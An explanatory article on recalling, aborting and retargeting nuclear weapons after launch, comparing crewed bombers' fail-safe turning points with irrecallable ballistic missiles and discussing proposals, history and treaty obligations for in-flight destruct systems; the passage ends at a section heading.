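# Recall, abort and retargeting of nuclear weapons after launch: crewed bombers, ballistic missiles and uncrewed vehicles

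## What it takes to stop a nuclear weapon after it has left

Recall, abort and retargeting are ways to change what happens to a nuclear weapon after it has left. Recall means ordering an aircraft or other carrier to return with its weapon still aboard. Abort means destroying, disarming or diverting a weapon in flight so that its warhead does no harm at a target. Retargeting means changing where the weapon will strike, either before launch or in flight. The options depend mostly on the type of weapon. An air force can turn a crewed bomber around hours after take-off. A ballistic missile, which is boosted by a rocket onto a high arc and then coasts to its target, cannot return. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Use Authority*, nobody can recall or abort a nuclear-armed missile after launch.

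Most of the American arsenal consists of missiles, which, unlike bombers, cannot turn back after launch. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Delivery Systems* lists 400 land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 240 ballistic missiles on 14 submarines, and 60 nuclear-capable heavy bombers.

In a 1960 study reproduced in *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), planners at the US National Security Council counted recall as an important advantage of bombers. They thought it "questionable" that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the evidence of a warning system alone. By 1979 the US war plan contained an option for such a launch, known as launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed.

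In 2018 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, confirmed the existence of Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo that would take days rather than minutes to cross an ocean. Its operators would have plenty of time to correct a mistake but might have no way to do so.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the proper authority orders its use, and it must never go off otherwise. In the United States that authority is the president. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2020), any use at any level requires explicit presidential orders. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call these two demands the "always/never" requirement and see them as opposed. For example, a lock that keeps a thief from using a weapon can also keep a crew under attack from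 using it. Letting junior commanders fire on their own makes retaliation more certain, but it also makes a wrongful launch more likely. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states which delegate in this way early in a crisis endanger stability.

The United States worked on making sure its nuclear weapons would always work when ordered before it turned to preventing their unauthorized use. The physicist Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, points out that the country began fitting code locks to its weapons overseas only in the 1960s, when it already owned 20,000 weapons. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

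Under the rules in the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. These limits apply only until the weapon receives its enabling signals. A modern warhead needs two. A person has to enter one, as evidence of human intent, and the weapon is not allowed to store it. Sensors supply the other when the warhead has followed the path of a real delivery, which for a ballistic missile means leaving the atmosphere and re-entering it. Each signal operates its own switch, which requires a pattern so specific that lightning or static electricity will almost never trigger it.

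Suppose a president orders a launch because of a false alarm. The intent signal is genuine and the missile flies its planned path, so every safeguard in the warhead opens as it should. None of the safeguards checks whether the reason for the order was true. After launch, preventing a detonation depends on somebody reaching the weapon from outside.

And here the two demands collide again, since a receiver that lets headquarters stop a weapon is also something an enemy might try to use. Test missiles often carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio. The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles in the Cold War, refused to put them on operational missiles for fear that the Soviets would find a way to blow up the whole force in mid-flight. (The account is the journalist Eric Schlosser's, by way of Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*.)

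### Mistaken use and unauthorized use

Mistaken use occurs when the proper authority orders a nuclear weapon launched in error or on false information. If a weapon is launched without that authority's order, through an accident, an insider or an intruder, the use is unauthorized. Arguments about nuclear safety often fail to distinguish the two.

In an exchange in *Arms Control Today* in October 2024, Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, objected to a claim that the United States had no system at all for dealing with a mistaken or unauthorized launch. He noted that any launch control center can send an "inhibit launch" order to a silo, that there are manual locks and safing pins, and that the Air Force runs studies to find ways around its own safeguards. The physicist von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, replied that he was worried about a launch that is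 "authorized but mistaken", not an unauthorized one. Such a launch would be ordered by a president who has had less than ten minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

Costlow's safeguards do little to solve von Hippel's problem, because pins and locks prevent unauthorized launches but don't stop a crew with a valid order. An inhibit order might still help if the president had second thoughts before ignition, but there would be little time. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put the American launch process at two minutes for an ICBM and twelve for a submarine missile. More generally, the American command system concentrates on preventing unauthorized use before the president has authorized anything, according to an essay in War on the Rocks.

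Stopping the weapon requires something different in each case. After a mistaken order, everyone down the chain of command has acted properly, and only the authority that gave the order can correct it. If a general who thought the president was wrong could cancel a launch, the "always" requirement would fail the first time a general misjudged. Frankel's rule is that only those who may order a launch can rule it illegitimate and order the weapon's destruction. A government that delegates launch authority in a crisis has to delegate the authority to destroy as well. Correcting a mistaken order therefore depends on the authority that gave it receiving better information within minutes.

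After an unauthorized launch, the people who fired the weapon won't help to stop it, and they may hold working codes. Headquarters therefore has to be able to command the weapon without them, using a channel they can't close and codes they don't have. This is why Frankel wants different people to control launching a weapon and destroying it at every level that lacks the authority to decide on a launch.

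A crewed bomber shows how much the difference matters. If the order was a mistake, the crew will presumably be very glad to hear it, and will turn round. If the crew has gone rogue, a recall message is a radio call that nobody aboard intends to answer. (A forged order from an intruder falls somewhere between. Nobody authorized the flight, but the crew believes that somebody did, and a genuine message can still put that right.)

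### Platform and delivery vehicle

Whether a nuclear weapon system can come back after launch depends on which part is meant. A launch platform is the aircraft, submarine, silo or vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon and releases it, and it is normally expected to be used again. A delivery vehicle is the missile, torpedo or bomb that takes the warhead the rest of the way, and it is not expected to return. The Department of Defense counts an ICBM as both, while *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) classes the missile's launch facility as the platform. The second convention is more useful here because the silo stays in place when the missile is launched.

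The B-52H, the older of the two American heavy bombers, can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, which are winged missiles that steer themselves all the way to the target. It no longer carries nuclear bombs, apparently because planners stopped believing that it could get through modern air defenses (Kristensen, *B-52 Bomber No Longer Delivers Nuclear Gravity Bombs*). Instead, the crew releases the missiles from well outside those defenses. Headquarters can call the aircraft home with all its missiles aboard at any time before then. Once the crew has released the missiles, they generally fly on even if headquarters recalls the aircraft.

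The change of weapon therefore made the last chance of recall come earlier. A crew with bombs has to fly to the target, as the newer B-2 stealth bomber still does, so headquarters can turn it back almost until it drops them. If the crew carries cruise missiles, headquarters has to recall it before it launches them, which happens much earlier. A cruise missile may then fly for hours, but headquarters can't recall it because it has no equipment for receiving new orders. Frankel thought that designers could add this equipment with a minor loss of range.

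Such equipment would also slightly blur the distinction between abort and retargeting. If a cruise missile received a new order and flew to an empty stretch of ocean, retargeting would have aborted its attack. The missile still could not be recalled in the strict sense, because it has no way to land.

### The five steps of a stop

Frankel divided the job of stopping an unauthorized missile into detecting the launch, relaying the news to a control center, deciding, sending a destruct signal and informing other countries. If the job is to cover mistaken orders and crewed aircraft too, a slightly different list works better:

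1. Somebody discovers the error.
2. The proper authority decides to stop the weapon.
3. Headquarters sends the order.
4. The vehicle, or its crew, verifies the order and obeys it.
5. The threatened country becomes convinced that the danger has passed.

After an unauthorized launch, commanders need to find out that a weapon has left. Satellites that watch for the heat of rocket exhaust can detect a ballistic missile launch, including one by their own country. They can't detect a cruise missile, which is much cooler, so Frankel proposed a small transmitter to report each launch to the home country. After a mistaken launch order, everyone in command already knows that the weapon has left, but they need to learn that the reason for the order was false. Often that means a warning system has to correct its own report. The US military plans for such errors. Hayes (2026), summarizing a Strategic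 Command instruction on missile warning, describes procedures for avoiding them and for managing those that still occur.

Deciding to abort a missile is harder than deciding to recall a bomber. A recalled bomber lands with its weapons and can take off again, so a president loses fairly little by calling it back on a mere suspicion that the alarm is false. A president who aborts a retaliatory missile strike while still in doubt destroys those missiles, and if the attack turns out to be real, the ones left in their silos may not survive it.

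The order must then reach the weapon. US doctrine provides for such orders. The official definition of "force direction", given in Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), covers the termination, destruction and disablement of nuclear weapons as well as their execution. But the command center in Omaha sends its emergency messages to the crews of silos, bombers and submarines, and a missile crew cannot stop a missile after launch. A vehicle under way would need its own receiver and a link that could reach it beyond the horizon. For a torpedo, the link would have to work underwater, where radio communication is difficult, as Horowitz and colleagues note.

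Verification protects "always", the requirement that weapons work whenever their use is ordered. An enemy can use an easily faked stop order to disarm the force, but a stop order that is too hard to authenticate may fail when it is needed. Designers also have to decide what happens when no message arrives. Under a procedure the United States adopted in 1958, bombers flew to a set point and then went home unless they received a "go" order. Silence therefore had the effect of a stop order for these bombers, whereas a missile in flight continues if no message arrives.

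The other side has to be able to see that an aborted weapon is no longer a threat. Frankel observes that a signal that disarms the warhead would be the cheapest and simplest way to abort, but that it can't be the only one. A disarmed warhead on its way to a city looks the same on radar as a live one, and a country that launches on warning might retaliate against a dud. A bomber can show fairly easily that it has aborted, because radar can see it flying away. For a cruise missile, Frankel suggested a climb to an altitude where radar could detect it, with a beacon to announce the change of course. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow obliges each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized launch that could risk nuclear war. The other side might not believe the notice, however, if it can see a missile on its screens.

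A stop fails if any step fails. If each step had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 60 percent of the time. The 90 percent figure is illustrative, and independence is a generous assumption, because a crisis bad enough to produce a mistaken order is likely to strain the radio links and the adversary's trust at the same time.

### Five weapons compared

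A weapon's point of no return is the last moment at which someone can still stop it. For today's ballistic and cruise missiles, that moment comes when the missile leaves its platform. Horowitz and colleagues leave open whether operators can recall the Poseidon torpedo. If they can't, Russia could be negotiating an end to a war while a nuclear torpedo it could no longer stop was still more than a day away from New York. They also consider a vehicle that loiters in the air or water, waiting for permission to strike. Launching it need not mean that an attack has begun, so its point of no return would come after launch, provided that it could still receive orders.

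The table covers American weapons, apart from the torpedo, which is Russian.

| Weapon | Who or what is aboard | Can it receive an order after leaving? | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed bomber (B-52H, B-2) | A crew, with cruise missiles or bombs | Yes, by radio to the crew, while the link holds | Release of the missile or bomb |
| Land-based missile (Minuteman III) | Automatic guidance and a warhead | No | Ignition, about two minutes into the launch process |
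| Submarine missile (Trident II) | Automatic guidance and warheads; the crew stays in the submarine | No | Launch from the tube, about twelve minutes into the launch process |
| Air-launched cruise missile | A flight computer and a warhead | Generally not | Release from the bomber |
| Nuclear torpedo (Poseidon) | Onboard software and a warhead | Not publicly known; radio works poorly underwater | Launch, if it cannot receive orders; otherwise unknown |

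## The case for bombers with crews that turn back unless ordered on

Supporters of crewed bombers argue that a government that only suspects a nuclear attack needs a response it can reverse. In March 1958 the US Air Force believed it had one. In the *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the Air Force's chief of staff told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, that he had ordered the Strategic Air Command (SAC) to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defense emergency. SAC would brief crews before take-off to turn back at a set point unless they received a "go" word. President Eisenhower approved the system the same year, according to Burr. The Air Force first called it "fail safe" and later "positive control".

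The Chief of Staff was worried about losing the bombers on the ground. Warning of an attack was poor, Washington needed too long to decide, and SAC had no authority to send up its alert force in the meantime. Taking off early made the bombers more likely to survive an attack on their bases and be available for a real order. The turning point was meant to ensure that they did not attack without one.

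### A launch short of war

The idea goes back at least to 1956 and to RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), by a RAND team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, found that if there were signs of a Soviet raid, SAC's commander would not consider evacuating his bases until the air defense commander had declared a national alert. Such alerts disrupted the civilian economy, so the air defense commander could declare one only on clear evidence. A well-planned raid was unlikely to provide that evidence before the bombs fell.

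RAND proposed a scale of responses instead. SAC would assemble crews and ready aircraft on weak evidence, but would need somewhat better evidence to order a take-off or a flight toward the targets with a fail-safe return. The most extreme responses were firing missiles and launching bombers without recall, about which the team wrote, "Their cost is the cost of World War III."

The team wanted to borrow a method from factory quality control, the sequential likelihood ratio test, to decide when to act. As new aircraft appear on the radar, analysts compare how probable the whole pattern would be in a raid with how probable it would be in ordinary traffic. They wait for more data until the ratio passes a threshold, then act. More drastic responses would have higher thresholds, so false alarms would trigger mild responses fairly often and drastic ones very rarely. The fail-safe rule makes launching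 bombers a much less drastic response, because a launch on a false alarm no longer starts a war, so SAC can order it on weaker evidence.

RAND accepted that this approach would produce regular false alarms. The team argued that a force that never reacts to a false alarm may not react in time to a real attack.

SAC used one of the lower steps on 24 November 1961, when headquarters lost contact with all three of its missile-warning radar sites at once. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation recounts that B-52 crews across the United States started their engines, under instructions not to take off without further orders. A bomber already flying near the Greenland site then radioed it and reported that nobody had attacked it. The cause was an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado through which all the supposedly separate lines ran.

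The Chief of Staff expected the coming early-warning radars to pick up false targets, so he would not want to act on their warnings by launching missiles that "could not be turned back". He was willing to send crewed bombers on the same evidence, which he thought he could do "without the slightest risk". That was too strong, since a nuclear-armed bomber can always crash, but he meant the risk of starting a war by mistake.

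Two years later civilian officials came to a similar view. In July 1960 the Planning Board of the National Security Council was reviewing how the United States should respond to warning of an attack, now that it relied increasingly on missiles. Bombers could take off on a warning, but the board had doubts about launching "irrecallable" missiles on warning alone. Radar in the far north would detect Soviet bombers early enough for SAC to get its own into the air. A new radar network would give at best fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack, and the board was not confident that its warnings would be reliable. It considered it "essential" to avoid launching missiles on a false warning. Burr adds that the board wanted a dependable system for reporting actual nuclear explosions, and reads this as tacit support for holding missiles back until the first warheads had landed.

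*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that a group of Air Force consultants made a related point that September. The consultants rejected any strategy that relied entirely on quick reaction to warning, because the warning might not come or might be false.

Recall is not the only answer to this problem. When an Air Force general tried to win over Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, to a warning satellite by saying that it would let the country launch on warning, McNamara was furious. By a witness's account, which the National Security Archive (2019) quotes, he replied that the United States would never do that under Kennedy, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. (He may not have been consistent. In November 1961 he had assured a senator that fifteen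 minutes' warning was enough time to launch every alert bomber and a good many missiles.)

The ability to recall bombers partly makes up for their vulnerability on the ground. A bomber parked beside a runway has to take off before anyone can confirm that an attack is under way, while a missile that can survive an attack in its silo can stay there until the facts are known.

### From the alarm to the release of the bomb

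SAC began keeping armed bombers on ground alert in October 1957. According to Strategic Air Command's *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), 11 percent of its bombers and tankers stood alert that year, a third in 1960 and half by July 1961. Readers of Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, an enthusiastic magazine article of 1958, could follow most of what would happen to them in an alarm, and declassified records fill in some of the rest:

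1. Alert. Radar operators see something that they cannot identify. In an underground command post near Omaha, SAC's commander or a deputy picks one of scores of prepared war plans and sends it to some or all of about 70 bases.
2. Take-off. The crews wait close to their loaded aircraft and can leave within 15 minutes. They don't know whether they are flying a drill or going to war.
3. Flight to the turning point. The point lies outside enemy territory and varies with the mission. Headquarters expects to learn long before the bombers get there whether the attack is real. If it isn't, headquarters calls them home.
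4. Message traffic. The crew makes radio contact with ground stations along the route, which pass on whatever Omaha has sent.
5. Authentication. A crew that receives a go order checks it with its base and cross-checks both the message and the radio frequency, in case an enemy is imitating headquarters. It then needs a further order to confirm the first.
6. Continue or return. A crew without a confirmed order must turn round at the point. A crew with one flies on, though headquarters can still reverse the order.
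7. Unlocking and arming. The crew prepares the bombs for use.
8. Release. After this nobody can recall the weapon.

In this system, someone aboard had to carry out every step after the alert. The early steps require little judgment, and an autopilot could in principle fly to a point and turn back if it received no order. SAC wanted more than one person for the later steps. Burr (2010) describes a film SAC made about its command post, in which bomber crews could drop their weapons only if they acted together, starting with authenticating the order.

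Apparently no equipment on the B-52 enforced this. Burr cites the memoir of Don Clawson, an Air Force pilot, who wrote that the aircraft had no electronic interlock to stop a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. Looking back, Clawson was amazed at the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity. A second person can stop one disturbed airman, but nothing aboard would have stopped a whole crew that agreed to attack without an order.

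SAC used this message system in "Head Start", a test it ran from a base in Maine between 15 September and 15 December 1958. SAC kept B-52s in the air around the clock on a route over Canada and Greenland, so a go order would have had to reach crews already in flight. Headquarters sent them frequent "Foxtrot" messages marked "no answer required". A Foxtrot message marked "no test" would have committed the crew to combat. A crew that keeps hearing regular messages knows that its radio works, and the routine messages also hide the real order. Wainstein and colleagues describe a general SAC policy of keeping its lines busy at all times, partly so that an enemy listening in would notice no jump in traffic in an emergency.

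The Head Start bombers flew without nuclear weapons for the first few weeks, until Eisenhower allowed them to carry the weapons in mid-October. Air Force leaders were skeptical of SAC's first report on the test and sent it back. The flights still grew into a standing airborne alert, with as many as 12 armed bombers aloft at a time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The alert ended after armed B-52s crashed in Spain and Greenland.

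### How often the go word arrived

The Chief of Staff reported in his memorandum that SAC had passed the go word to 95 percent of the aircraft in tests over the preceding months, and that he expected to get close to 100 percent soon.

Wainstein and colleagues, who wrote their history for the Department of Defense, report a less favorable result. SAC tested the procedure from 15 November 1957 to 15 January 1958 under the code name NOAHS ARK. It grouped the bombers' outbound routes into 12 and had units fly missions along each. Crews had to receive the go code from a ground station before reaching the turning point, and afterwards they reported to headquarters what they had received. Of 65 missions, 50 (77 percent) succeeded. The main causes of failure were poor crew briefing and deficiencies in the supporting ground facilities. Wainstein and colleagues still judge that the concept "proved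 basically reliable".

The two figures may not conflict. The Chief of Staff counted aircraft, whereas a NOAHS ARK mission could consist of several, and his 95 percent may include other flights. But only the 77 percent figure comes with dates, a method and a number of trials, and the Chief of Staff was arguing for the procedure when he gave the other. The lower figure is probably the safer guide to how the system performed that winter.

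In a war, a crew that missed the go word would have gone home. If all 15 failures were of this kind, almost a quarter of the missions would have failed to attack when the president ordered it, but none would have attacked without his order. Someone who mainly fears an accidental war would prefer a system that fails this way.

Both tests measured whether a message reached crews on their way to the turning point, so neither figure shows how often a recall would have worked. A president recalling bombers after the go order would have had to reach them beyond that point, perhaps while nuclear weapons were exploding. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, wrote in October 1957 that it would be "next to impossible" to redirect the force by long-range radio once it was in the air. Wainstein and colleagues think he probably exaggerated, and he did want money for new radios. By March 1960 SAC had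 the new radios and was using four ground stations with single-sideband sets, which carried voice much farther than the old equipment. Nuclear explosions could still black out the signal, though, and an enemy could destroy the transmitters, which were fixed in place and unprotected.

Time told its readers that headquarters could reverse the war order "all the way to bomb-drop point". Headquarters had the authority to do so, but its radios might not have reached the bombers.

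### What a turning point cannot correct

General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the procedure foolproof. According to Time, no SAC bomber had yet reached its turning point after an emergency take-off for an unidentified radar signal. This record was reassuring about ordinary false alarms, which headquarters had resolved while the bombers were still flying out.

A false alarm is harder to handle if it lasts until the bombers reach the turning point. The president then has to choose between sending them on and letting them go home, where they could be destroyed on the ground if the attack is real. The procedure postpones this decision by the length of the flight out, which is much longer than a missile launch allows. If he gives the go order by mistake, authentication confirms only that the order is genuine. Preventing a mistaken strike then depends on someone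 finding the error and getting a recall through to the crews before they release their weapons.

A rule to turn back unless ordered on does not protect against a go order sent by mistake or without authority. In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, somebody accidentally transmits attack orders to SAC bombers. The president did not order the attack, so it counts as unauthorized use, but the orders look proper to the crews. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, a psychotic general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union.

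In 1963 and 1964 the Air Force prepared a film in reply, "SAC Command Post", which toured the underground headquarters and explained presidential control, the authentication of orders and the return of any bomber that received no go message. It was a better reply to Kubrick than to Burdick and Wheeler, because it dealt mostly with who could order an attack and much less with orders sent in error. Burr found no evidence that the Air Force ever showed the film. He suspects that celebrating readiness for nuclear war no longer suited President Johnson, who wanted calmer relations with Moscow. The film left out a secret program, begun under Eisenhower, to delegate the president's decision in advance for certain emergencies, so a valid go order might not have come from the president.

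The rule also depends on the crew knowing where it is. On 23 August 1962, a nuclear-armed B-52 on airborne alert was supposed to fly southwest across the Arctic Ocean, from the northern tip of Canada's Ellesmere Island to Alaska. The crew made a navigational error and flew a course 20 degrees too far north. The bomber came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace near Wrangel Island, where the Americans believed the Soviets had interceptors with a radius of 400 miles. This account comes from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of incidents, which relies chiefly on *The Limits of Safety*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan.

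That crew had not received a go order and did not intend to attack, but the Soviets could not have known this from the aircraft's course. A crew so far off its route might also miss a turning point. SAC decided to move the flights to a less provocative route, but it had not issued orders for the change by October. Its bombers kept flying the old route 24 hours a day throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

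### Bombers off alert

SAC ended the bombers' alert on 28 September 1991, and American bombers have not stood routine nuclear alert since. If a false warning of a missile attack came today, the president could not send bombers toward their turning points as a precaution, because none would be waiting with nuclear weapons aboard. SAC stood down its older Minuteman II missiles on the same day as the bombers. The rest of the Minuteman force, which unlike the bombers could not be recalled, stayed ready to launch within minutes, and the National Security Archive notes that the end of the Cold War did not change this.

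Taking the bombers off alert had its own advantages. An aircraft without nuclear weapons aboard can't crash with them or carry them off course. Headquarters would also have longer to cancel a mistaken order to use bombers, because ground crews would first have to load the weapons, and it could still recall the aircraft after take-off.

Recall can still matter in a crisis that builds slowly. A president who expected one could put bomber crews back on alert. As in 1958, bombers could then be launched on uncertain evidence without yet committing to an attack. Headquarters would have longer to recall a B-2 carrying bombs than a B-52 carrying cruise missiles.

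## Whether ballistic missiles should carry a way to destroy them in flight

Headquarters can recall a bomber but cannot stop or redirect a ballistic missile in flight. In *Moving Away from Doomsday*, Nunn (2001) imagined a military officer briefing a new president on the war plan. The officer admits that "we have no capacity to divert missiles or destroy them in flight", and adds that Russia has no such capacity either.

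Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), wanted both countries to fit their missiles with a destruct-after-launch system, the equipment and codes that let a country destroy its own missile in flight. Aviation Week's *CHEAP MISSILE DEFENSE* reported his view that this was the shortest and cheapest route to missile defense. That is true only for some launches, because a destruct system works only if the missile's owner wants to stop it. It could deal with a launch by what Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, calls a "renegade colonel", or with a launch on a false alarm, but a deliberate attack would still require an interceptor.

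The idea is older than Nunn's campaign. Frankel, who published a detailed design in 1990, cites a 1979 article by the physicist Richard Garwin on launching land-based missiles under attack. According to the National Security Archive, Garwin saw such launches as a way to strengthen deterrence.

### Explosives on test missiles

The United States already destroys its own missiles in flight, but only unarmed ones. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes the traditional method, in which an officer tracks the flight with equipment spread along the test range and sends a radio signal to destroy the missile if it becomes unstable or strays too far from its path. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a range safety officer blew up its boosters, and Frankel adds that another officer came within seconds of destroying the third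 Trident II test missile. In November 2023 the Air Force announced that it had destroyed an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific after something went wrong during a test flight.

So the hardware works, but a test is much easier than a war. The range staff know when the launch will happen, have only one missile to watch, and use a simple rule about its path to decide when to destroy it. A missile launched on a false alarm flies on its intended path, so somebody has to decide that the launch itself was wrong.

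The Navy's plans would make test missiles a less useful model. It wants missiles fired from submarines to carry software that compares their position with a stored flight path and ends the flight if they cross a boundary, without a human command. General Wayne Monteith, who commanded the Air Force wing at Cape Canaveral, called this safer than having a person in the loop. The Air Force estimates that an officer takes three and a half seconds longer than the software. If the ranges switch to such software, test missiles may lose their radio command link, the part an operational destruct system would most need to copy. The Navy also worries that an enemy could jam or fake the satellite navigation signals. Software working from a false position could destroy a missile that was working properly.

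### Why the Strategic Air Command refused

General Thomas Power, who ran SAC from 1957 to 1964, feared similar sabotage. He warned that any means of calling a missile back or blowing it up would offer a "fail-disable potential for knowledge agents to 'dud'" it. (The quotation is from Schlosser's book, via the article that Amida reprints.) By "knowledge agents" he presumably meant spies or disloyal insiders who had learned the codes or how the device worked.

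Power had a good argument even if sabotage was unlikely, because a stolen master code, or a flaw shared by every receiver, might destroy all the missiles launched within minutes. The country might discover the theft only after it had fired. Occasional faults would matter much less. If faulty receivers destroyed one missile in every thousand launched, the United States, which has 640 land- and submarine-based ballistic missiles, would lose less than one on average and could ignore the problem. Someone who weighs the risk of losing every missile against the risk of a single unauthorized launch could reasonably prefer to leave the receivers out.

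Deterrence could suffer even if the destruct codes were safe. An enemy who wrongly believed that his spies had them might think a first strike worth the gamble. He might also hope to talk a president into calling off the retaliation while it was on its way, which he could not hope for if he knew that nobody could stop the missiles.

McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, told Frankel in 1989 that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk" of an enemy using the system, but no engineer could honestly promise that.

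Retired submarine commanders disliked the idea for more practical reasons. Frankel found them "extremely uncomfortable" with destruct systems, mainly because the extra equipment would make their missiles more complex and less reliable. They were even more hostile to code locks, which the Navy did not then have on its weapons. When Frankel pressed them to choose, they somewhat preferred destruct systems. A destruct system acts only after launch, so unlike a lock, it would not stop a captain from firing his missiles.

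Frankel hoped that this preference might get postlaunch controls onto submarines, where attempts to introduce locks had failed. The Navy has since put coded controls on its missile submarines, which weakens that part of his case. He also argued that a destruct system would be a worthwhile independent safeguard even on missiles with locks, and an incident in October 2010 supports him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a launch control center in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former missile launch officer, pointed out that during that time the launch centers could not detect and cancel an unauthorized launch attempt. The card would not have affected a destruct system with its own radio link.

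### A promise from 1971

Supporters can also cite Article 2 of the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow on nuclear accidents. It requires a country that loses control of a weapon to notify the other and immediately make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later described this as an international obligation to make every feasible effort to prevent an accidental nuclear war.

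Frankel thought it remarkable that the United States had signed such a promise but built no means of keeping it. The government's summary of the treaty omitted the clause. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defense contractors. He also asked former officials, including Robert McNamara and former CIA director William Colby, whether anyone had studied the question, but he found no official study.

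How much the clause requires is debatable. Frankel reads a promise to destroy a stray weapon as implying a promise to have the means to do so. But "every effort" could mean every effort possible with existing equipment. A government that cannot reach its missile after launch would then comply by doing very little. Article 1 lets each country judge which technical improvements are necessary. In almost two decades neither government had changed the wording or deployed a destruct system, which suggests that neither read the clause as strictly as Frankel did.

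The article is also limited to incidents that are accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained. If a president orders retaliation because of a false alarm, the launch is authorized and can be explained. The treaty is therefore a fairly strong argument for a system to stop unauthorized launches but a weak one for a system to stop mistaken ones.

Soon after Frankel's article, a federal advisory committee on nuclear fail-safe measures assessed whether destruct devices on all American nuclear weapons were desirable and feasible, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the committee, and the Korean edition of NTI's summary says that one of its five study groups worked on remote destruction. The government has released the final report only with redactions, and large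 parts of the review remain secret. Missiles still carried no destruct devices 24 years after the report, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016).

### From launch to destruct signal

Frankel's system begins with a reliable report that a missile has been launched. For a land-based missile, the report could come from a radar near the field, sensors beside the silo or a circuit in the launch control center. Early-warning satellites would provide a second report. For a submarine-launched missile, the report could come from the satellites or from radars on other ships.

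The report would go to a control center that holds the destruct codes, where somebody has to judge whether the launch was legitimate. Under Frankel's rule, anyone with authority to launch must also have authority to destroy. Successive presidents gave senior and mid-grade generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, according to declassified documents that Blair (2014) describes in a review of Schlosser's book. Those officers would therefore have needed destruct codes too, which would have given a spy more places to look for them.

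If the center decides to abort, the missile will already be beyond the horizon, so the signal would normally go through satellites. Two or three in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator, would cover most flight paths. Satellites in lower polar orbits might have to cover the rest.

Frankel calculated how powerful the satellite's transmitter would have to be:

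1. Data rate. The satellite sends 50 different codes of 32 bits each, and repeats each one six times. That makes 9,600 bits. It has ten minutes, but Frankel assumes that it is silent for most of them and transmits for only 60 seconds in all. The rate is therefore 160 bits per second, and the receiver needs a bandwidth (Δν) of about 160 hertz.
2. Noise. A receiver with a noise temperature (T) of 300 kelvin, about room temperature, produces random noise of its own. Its power is kTΔν, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 160 = 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts.
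3. Satellite antenna. At a wavelength (λ) of 10 centimeters, a dish 40 centimeters across has a beam just wide enough to cover the Earth. The signal is 158 times stronger than it would be if the satellite radiated equally in all directions. This factor is the gain, G.
4. Missile antenna. It receives equally well from every direction, so the missile does not have to point it. Its effective area (σ) is λ²/4π, or about 8 square centimeters.
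5. Margin. A signal ten times as strong as the noise is normally good enough. Frankel asks for 100 times, to allow for losses in the equipment.

The satellite is 42,000 kilometers from the center of the Earth, and Frankel uses that figure for its distance from the missile (R). The power it needs is

P = 100 × kTΔν × 4πR² / (Gσ) = 100 × (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹) × (2.22 × 10¹⁶) / (158 × 8 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 12 watts.

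That is roughly the power of a household LED bulb. According to Frankel, the requirement for a satellite 2,000 kilometers up is one twenty-fifth of that.

Fifty codes would be enough to destroy the missiles from an unauthorized launch by one squadron. If a president launched all 400 land-based missiles by mistake, destroying them would take 400 codes, assuming one warhead on each. Sending those in the same ten minutes would take eight times the data rate and so eight times the power, a little under 100 watts, which a communications satellite can easily supply.

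The calculation accounts only for noise from the receiver itself. An enemy could jam a signal this faint. After an accidental launch, however, the country most likely to have a suitable jammer is the missile's target, which would want the signal to get through.

Frankel therefore expected the main costs to come from the satellites and from fitting a receiver and antenna into each re-entry vehicle, the heat-resistant shell that carries a warhead back into the atmosphere. He thought putting locks on naval weapons would be much cheaper.

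### Destroying the warhead and proving it

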